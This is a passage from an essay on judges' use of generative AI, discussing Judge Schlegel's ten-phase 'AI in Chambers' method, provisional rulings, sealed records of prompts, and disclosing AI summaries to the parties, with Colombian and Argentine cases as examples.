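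These checks are weakest for decisions that appeals courts review deferentially, such as which witness to believe or, as in *Loomis*, what sentence to impose. A model that drafts an explanation for a six-year sentence could just as easily write a reasonable one for five years, and an appeals court would probably accept either.

The comparison with clerks is also imperfect. A clerk who has read the file may raise a doubt that the judge did not ask about. A commercial tool, like COMPAS, can repeat the same flaw in many courts. Wu reports that Learned Hand, which makes AI for judges, says trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court use its product. If that product tended to shorten arguments about delay, defendants in all those courts could be at a disadvantage. But using a model can leave an exact record of the judge's questions and the model's answers, which a conversation in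 chambers rarely does.

### Deciding before consulting the model

*AI in Chambers* (Schlegel, 2025), by Judge Scott Schlegel of Louisiana's Fifth Circuit Court of Appeal, sets out a ten-phase method for working on a case. In the first phase, the judge reads the briefs and record, does preliminary research and settles the direction of the review without using generative AI.

The model then writes a neutral memo with no conclusions. Next, the judge tests the model's understanding by asking for the best argument on each side and for facts that one party emphasizes and the other ignores. Chambers staff record any errors they find. The judge asks for a draft only "once a position is set," and gives the model the result and the reasons. The later phases cover style, an AI review, a human check of citations and the record, a monthly review of how well the tool works, and a library of useful prompts.

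This would have helped Clark. His judge would have read about the delay herself before seeing the summary, and the question about ignored facts might have brought it to her attention again. She would have to spend time reading everything the summary was supposed to spare her, but she would still save time on drafting.

However, the method leaves a gap in the evidence for an appeal. In the first phase, the judge gives only a direction, not a written decision, and may settle the final position after reading the model's memo and arguments. A dated note of the judge's provisional ruling at the end of the first phase would fill this gap, just as a judge using COMPAS could write down a provisional sentence before opening the report. Clark's judge might write "deny, search justified, delay was short", which would show that she had considered the delay before the model wrote anything.

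A provisional view can also come too early. The newspaper El Cronista reports a Colombian prosecution for sexual offenses in which the defense found a draft conviction in the court's digital file before the trial had ended. The draft assessed the evidence, imposed 18 years in prison and showed signs of AI use. Colombia's Supreme Court ruled that the defendant's rights to due process and an impartial trial needed protection. A private note made after reading the briefs is much less serious than a finished conviction, but the judge should still wait until both sides have presented their cases.

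### Keeping prompts and telling the parties

Schlegel's method includes a record of the model's errors and a library of successful prompts, but it does not require judges to save every prompt and answer in a case. A full record would have settled the main question in Esquel, whether the trial judge had asked the model to polish his ruling or to write it. It would also show whether a judge had asked for several drafts with different results and picked the most convincing one.

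The Chubut justices' concern about secret deliberation is a good reason not to publish such records routinely, because judges need to be able to try out an argument without having to defend it later. A court could keep the records sealed and let appeals judges read them privately when there is a concrete sign of trouble, such as a leftover line from the AI's reply or an invented case. The records would show what the judge had asked for, though not what the judge was thinking.

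Disclosure would help the parties more, as long as it is specific and early enough. The Colombian appeal judge had announced using ChatGPT and printed its answers, but the Constitutional Court found that the judge had not fully met its transparency standard. Clark would learn even less from a sentence at the end of the order saying that AI had assisted the court, because he would know that he might have a complaint but not what it was.

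The judge could instead send the model's summary to both sides and give them a few days to correct it. Clark's lawyer would see that the summary had cut the discussion of the delay to one sentence. The judge would read the objection before ruling, so nobody would have to work out later whether the summary had been determinative. This would add a step to every motion, so it makes most sense where a summary covers disputed evidence and the ruling could send someone to prison.
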